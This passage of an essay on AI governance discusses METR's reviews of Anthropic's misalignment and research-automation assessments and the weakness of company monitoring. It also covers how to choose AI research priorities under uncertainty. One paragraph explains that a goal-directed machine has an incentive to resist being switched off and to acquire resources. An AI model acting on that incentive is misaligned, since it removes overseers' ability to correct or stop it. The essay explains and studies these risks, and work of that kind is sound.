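It also matters who can make the company act. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic about the threshold, which suggests that those ties haven't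 silenced it. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can only publish its findings and lacks a bank supervisor's power to order a stop.

### Findings of low risk that expire

In October 2026 METR reviewed another section of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

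The review was fairly brief and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it removed nothing. Some examples missing from the public version led the reviewers to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A finding that depends on an AI system's limited abilities stops holding as those abilities grow. Parents can keep medicine on a high shelf while their child is too small to reach it, but they need a locked cupboard before the child learns to climb. The August report covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review appeared on 20 October. If time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, the best systems could by then handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as in July.

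METR's reviews of automated research show how quickly a finding can become outdated. In May METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. It thought Anthropic's own evidence was inadequate, partly because the company relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed anyway because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that Opus 4.6 wasn't capable enough. That judgement was reasonable for Opus 4.6, but by 15 July, about ten weeks later, Anthropic had models that METR thinks may have crossed the early warning threshold, although METR still considered the risk of catastrophe from them low.

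Anyone who relies on such a finding should therefore attach a date to it. Suppose a dangerous project would take skilled people 320 hours, and the best system has a time horizon of 40 hours. Closing that gap would take three doublings, or about 11 months at the current pace and 21 months at the older one. A developer that needs a year to build proper safeguards should already have started. The real date could be earlier, because systems sometimes succeed at tasks well beyond their 50% horizon and because ability could change suddenly, which Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment.

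A new model should also prompt a new assessment before the date arrives, whether or not the public can use it. In July, Anthropic used its most capable model only internally, so a review tied to public releases would have missed it.

Outsiders can't easily set these dates. METR saw a great deal of private data for its November assessment, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. Still, a government that receives only the conclusion should at least ask which missing ability keeps the risk low, who is measuring that ability and when they will measure it again.

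The ministry has to ask itself the same questions. If machine translations fail its test in January, it has good reason to keep its translators for now, but it will need a new test by July.

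## Choosing research priorities when the course of progress is uncertain

People who fund or do research often have to commit for years, whereas a ministry can repeat its translation test every six months. A student who starts a doctorate in 2027 may finish in 2032 and then spend another decade on related problems. If today's methods lead to AGI, the obvious priorities are bigger models, better training and safety work on systems that companies already sell. If those methods stall, alternative methods and basic research on learning should come first.

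People who believe that AI progress is inevitable can easily overlook the choice of which methods to pursue. Their belief leaves open which methods will produce the progress, but funders and students tend to treat it as a forecast about whichever method is most successful now.

### The case for scale

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten the rest "by a large margin". Researchers keep building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but then progress levels off and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method and far more computation.

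The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton explains this by the falling price of computation. Researchers plan as though their computing power will stay the same, but much more computation becomes available soon after a typical project ends.

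Language models since 2019 have fitted Sutton's lesson well, because they learned grammar from text rather than from linguists' rules. He recommends search and learning, which are very general classes of method, so a new learning method that replaced the transformer would also prove him right. His argument depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, and he grants that if it didn't, human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve performance. By that argument, a funder who expects compute to grow more slowly in the 2030s has a reason to pay for some research that needs less compute.

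### Good ideas on the wrong hardware

Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) describes the downside of pursuing whichever research approach is currently most successful. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the computers and software of its time, not because it is better than the alternatives.

A lack of suitable hardware held neural networks back for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but training a large network requires huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, and ordinary processors were bad at that. In the 2000s researchers began training networks on graphics chips, which happened to suit the task, although engineers had developed them for video games and films. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to teach a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with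 two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Sutton can fairly count neural networks as a success for methods that rely on computation. But a funder in 1990 who backed only the methods that were working best would have dropped neural networks, and would have had good evidence for it.

Hooker worries that newer hardware makes such mistakes more likely. When she wrote, a new chip took two or three years and $30–80 million to develop, so chip makers designed for methods that already had a market. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips specialised for standard neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing one token after another. If chip makers optimise everything for transformers, text diffusion may never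 be tested fairly.

Hooker also thought that making models bigger was bringing smaller returns. In one of her examples, an image model had almost twice as many parameters as its predecessor but was only about one percentage point more accurate. Developers have since gained far more from scale than such examples suggested. Her historical argument still holds, but funders can't use it to identify which neglected ideas are good, since a method that runs badly on today's chips may simply be a bad method.

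*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

### Has AI research become narrower?

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) looked for signs of concentration in AI research. They picked out the AI papers from 1.84 million scientific preprints, used software to sort their contents into topics, and measured how evenly the papers were spread across the topics and how different the topics were from one another.

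On most of the study's measures, the diversity of AI research rose after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Papers with at least one company-employed author covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. They also had about twice as many citations, even after adjustment for topic and year. Companies concentrated on language, vision and computing infrastructure, while universities did relatively more work on health and ethics. The most prestigious American universities, including MIT and Stanford, which often work with companies, had some of the narrowest research profiles.

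"Narrowing" is a strong word for this result, because diversity mostly levelled off instead of falling. The measures also track each topic's share of papers, not the number of papers. A minor topic that falls from 5% of 1,000 papers to 2% of 20,000 has still grown from 50 papers to 400. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their data also end in August 2020, before the boom in language models.

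A model by Daron Acemoglu gives a good reason to expect too little diversity in research. Suppose a researcher spends ten years working on a second-best method. If the leading method fails, everyone benefits from her work, but she receives only a small part of that benefit. She would do better for herself by working on the leading method, even if society would be better off with somebody working on the alternative.

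Governments could pay her to continue, but they also want quick economic results, know less than researchers do about which unusual ideas are promising, and have small budgets compared with the technology companies.

### What AI researchers expected from scaling

A 2025 survey suggests that many researchers doubted the leading method even as it attracted heavy investment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scholarly society, ran the survey for a report by 24 experienced researchers. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI).

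Of the survey's 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents could skip topics. Only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76% may describe far fewer than 475 people. Those who answered may also have had a professional interest in the result, since few academics can afford to do research on scaling.

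The 76% is the share of respondents who answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", not the probability that scaling will fail. If each of them had given scaling a 30% chance of success, and everyone else 60%, the average would be about 37%, which is high enough to justify a lot of research on current methods.

Since then, the evidence has moved against the majority. METR's estimated time horizon for the best models has risen from under two hours to about a working week, mostly through more training and reinforcement learning. But AGI hasn't arrived, so the majority could still be right. The question will be hard to settle even in hindsight, because "current approaches" is vague. Someone could count reinforcement learning on a huge scale as a current approach, since OpenAI was already using it in 2024, or as the missing ingredient the sceptics had in mind.

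The same problem affects another answer. Nearly 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. In the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematician and a neural network found the argument and a symbolic program checked it, but nobody can say what percentage of that work was symbolic.

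*Teun van der Weij's Shortform* reports that 77% of respondents put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

### Safety research on today's methods

Safety researchers face the same choice between current methods and possible successors. In 2016 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, argued that work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, should start with current methods. He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AGI built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works.

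His first reason was that researchers could begin at once, because they already had learning algorithms to study, though these were still too weak to be dangerous. He also put the chance of prosaic AGI at more than 10%, and he thought that a different kind of AGI would probably share many of its techniques. Finally, he argued that failure would be informative, because if researchers found strong evidence that nobody could align prosaic AGI, governments would have a much better reason to coordinate against building it.

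Christiano also responded to people who wanted to delay safety work until they knew what AGI would look like. Suppose there are several possible designs, each needs completely different safety work, and the most likely has a 25% chance of being built. A researcher who works on that design now has a 25% chance of doing useful work. Waiting for certainty would therefore make each hour of work at most four times as useful, but it might leave few hours to do the work.

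His argument has aged well. Today's leading systems combine large neural networks with reinforcement learning, much as he expected, and 10% now looks low.

The case for more general theory is that safety work on one kind of system may not carry over to the next. The AAAI report calls current alignment techniques "extremely brittle" and questions whether any of them is the right approach. It also describes an argument that doesn't depend on how the system is built. A machine will usually achieve more of its goal, whatever that goal is, if it keeps running and acquires resources, so it has an incentive to resist being switched off. A theory of how to remove that incentive could apply to neural networks and to whatever replaces them.

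Such a theory is hard to test, though, and may arrive too late. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on general theory for many years, partly because some of its researchers thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. In 2024 it shifted its main focus to campaigning because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

### Quick projects and slow ones

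Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that one purpose of forecasting AI progress is to help safety researchers choose their projects. Suppose a researcher could spend the next ten years on one slow project or on five two-year projects. The slow project is worth ten units and each quick one is worth one, but a project counts only if she finishes it before AGI arrives.

If AGI has the same chance *h* of arriving each year, the slow project is worth an average of 10(1 − *h*)^10, and the quick projects together are worth an average of (1 − *h*)^2 + (1 − *h*)^4 + … + (1 − *h*)^10.

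| Yearly chance of AGI | Five quick projects | One slow project |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.2 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The slow project is better as long as the yearly chance of AGI is below about 14%, the rate at which AGI has an even chance of arriving within about four and a half years. The 2023 survey of AI researchers implies a yearly chance of about 3%, and the Metaculus forecast from early 2026 implies a little under 10%. She should choose the slow project on either of these forecasts, but the quick ones if she believes the AI Futures Project's November forecast.

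This answer could change if AI systems can finish a half-completed theory, because the slow project would then keep some of its value even if AGI came early. Safety work may also matter more if AGI comes early, because fewer people will have had time to do any. Christiano guessed that an hour of alignment work was perhaps ten times as important if AI came within 15 years as if it came later. At that ratio, someone who gave early AI only a 20% chance would expect about 71% of the value of her work to come from that case (0.2 × 10, compared with 0.8 × 1).

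That is a reason to prepare for early AGI even if it is unlikely, but the result depends heavily on the guess of ten. Sarma and colleagues add that if AGI arrives within one to four years, as some laboratory leaders expect, much of the preparation they recommend may come too late.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Research priorities can matter even if every possible capability arrives in the end. Nick Bostrom, who proposed the completion conjecture, argued in 2002 for "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies.

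Suppose a dangerous capability will arrive in 2032 and a defence against it in 2036, and that each year without the defence carries a 5% risk of disaster. The risk over the four years is 18.5%. If extra funding brings the defence forward to 2034, the risk falls to just under 10%. Delaying the dangerous capability by two years would reduce the risk by the same amount. Both technologies still arrive in either case.

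Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022 and described three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

- Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, as better monitoring of AI agents might.
- Defensive technologies limit the harm it does, as vaccines do for engineered viruses.
- Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for coal.

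Technologies that reduce risk are hard to prioritise because people often can't tell which ones they are. A program that finds faults in software helps defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. Safety research can also speed up the development of the systems it is meant to make safe. Christiano and others developed training from human feedback partly as alignment research, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT, which set off the investment boom. If safety research brings both the danger and the defence forward by two years, it doesn't shorten the time between them.

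Competition is also an obstacle, mainly to slowing the development of dangerous products, because a company that delays one may lose customers to a rival. Speeding up defences is the more practical half of the proposal because a government can pay for better defences without anyone else's agreement.

Prerequisites fix some of the order of inventions, as a determinist such as Barnett could object, but they don't determine which of two independent inventions comes first. Klinger and colleagues mention nuclear power, where early military demand locked the industry into a type of reactor less suitable for civilian use. If military funding could influence which reactor came to dominate, other funding can influence which AI technologies come first, though it is much harder to be sure that the influence will be good.

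### Dividing a budget between two futures

For example, a research council might have $100 million to divide between research that improves present methods and research that develops alternatives. It thinks there is an 80% chance that present methods lead to AGI and a 20% chance that they stall. Improving present methods is useful only if they lead to AGI, and developing alternatives is useful only if they stall.

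Suppose also that results grow with the square root of spending, so four times the money buys twice the results. If the council spends *x* million on present methods, its average result is 0.8√*x* + 0.2√(100 − *x*).

| Present methods | Alternatives | Result if present methods reach AGI | Result if they stall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100m | $0 | 10.0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| $94m | $6m | 9.7 | 2.4 | 8.25 |
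| $80m | $20m | 8.9 | 4.5 | 8.05 |
| $50m | $50m | 7.1 | 7.1 | 7.07 |

The best split between present methods and alternatives is about 94 to 6, because the first few million spent on alternatives achieve far more than the last few million spent on present methods. The average gain over spending everything on present methods is only 3%, but the council still has something if present methods stall. Spending any amount up to $22 million on alternatives is better than spending nothing on them.

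A funder also has to consider what others are funding. If the $100 million were the whole field's spending and $99 million of it already went to present methods, one more million would do about twice as much good on alternatives as on present methods. Because only the field as a whole needs a mixed portfolio, a small public funder could then reasonably spend its entire budget on alternatives, even if it believed that present methods would probably succeed.

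A mixed portfolio is a mistake if the first dollar spent on the unlikely line, weighted by its probability, buys less than the last dollar spent on the likely one. This can happen in several ways:

- Returns don't diminish. If every million buys the same amount of progress, all the money should go to the likelier future.
- The alternative has a high minimum cost. If it needs a new chip for $30 million before it produces anything, the council's average falls to 7.79 at best, which is worse than spending nothing on it. A larger funder might still find the chip worthwhile.
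- The council can afford to wait. If a stall would be obvious early and researchers could switch quickly, it could pay for alternatives later. The history of neural networks suggests that this is often too optimistic, because their basic algorithms took decades to develop.

Some research, such as work on better forecasting, is useful in both futures. If the council could find out in advance which future it was in, it would spend everything on the right line and get a result of 10 every time, which would be worth as much to it as an extra $47 million. Certainty isn't available, but even a modest improvement in its 80% estimate could be worth more than the 3% it gains by dividing its budget well. Sarma and colleagues recommend funding a wider range of forecasting methods and bringing in econometricians, cognitive scientists and historians of technology, who may question assumptions that AI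 researchers share.
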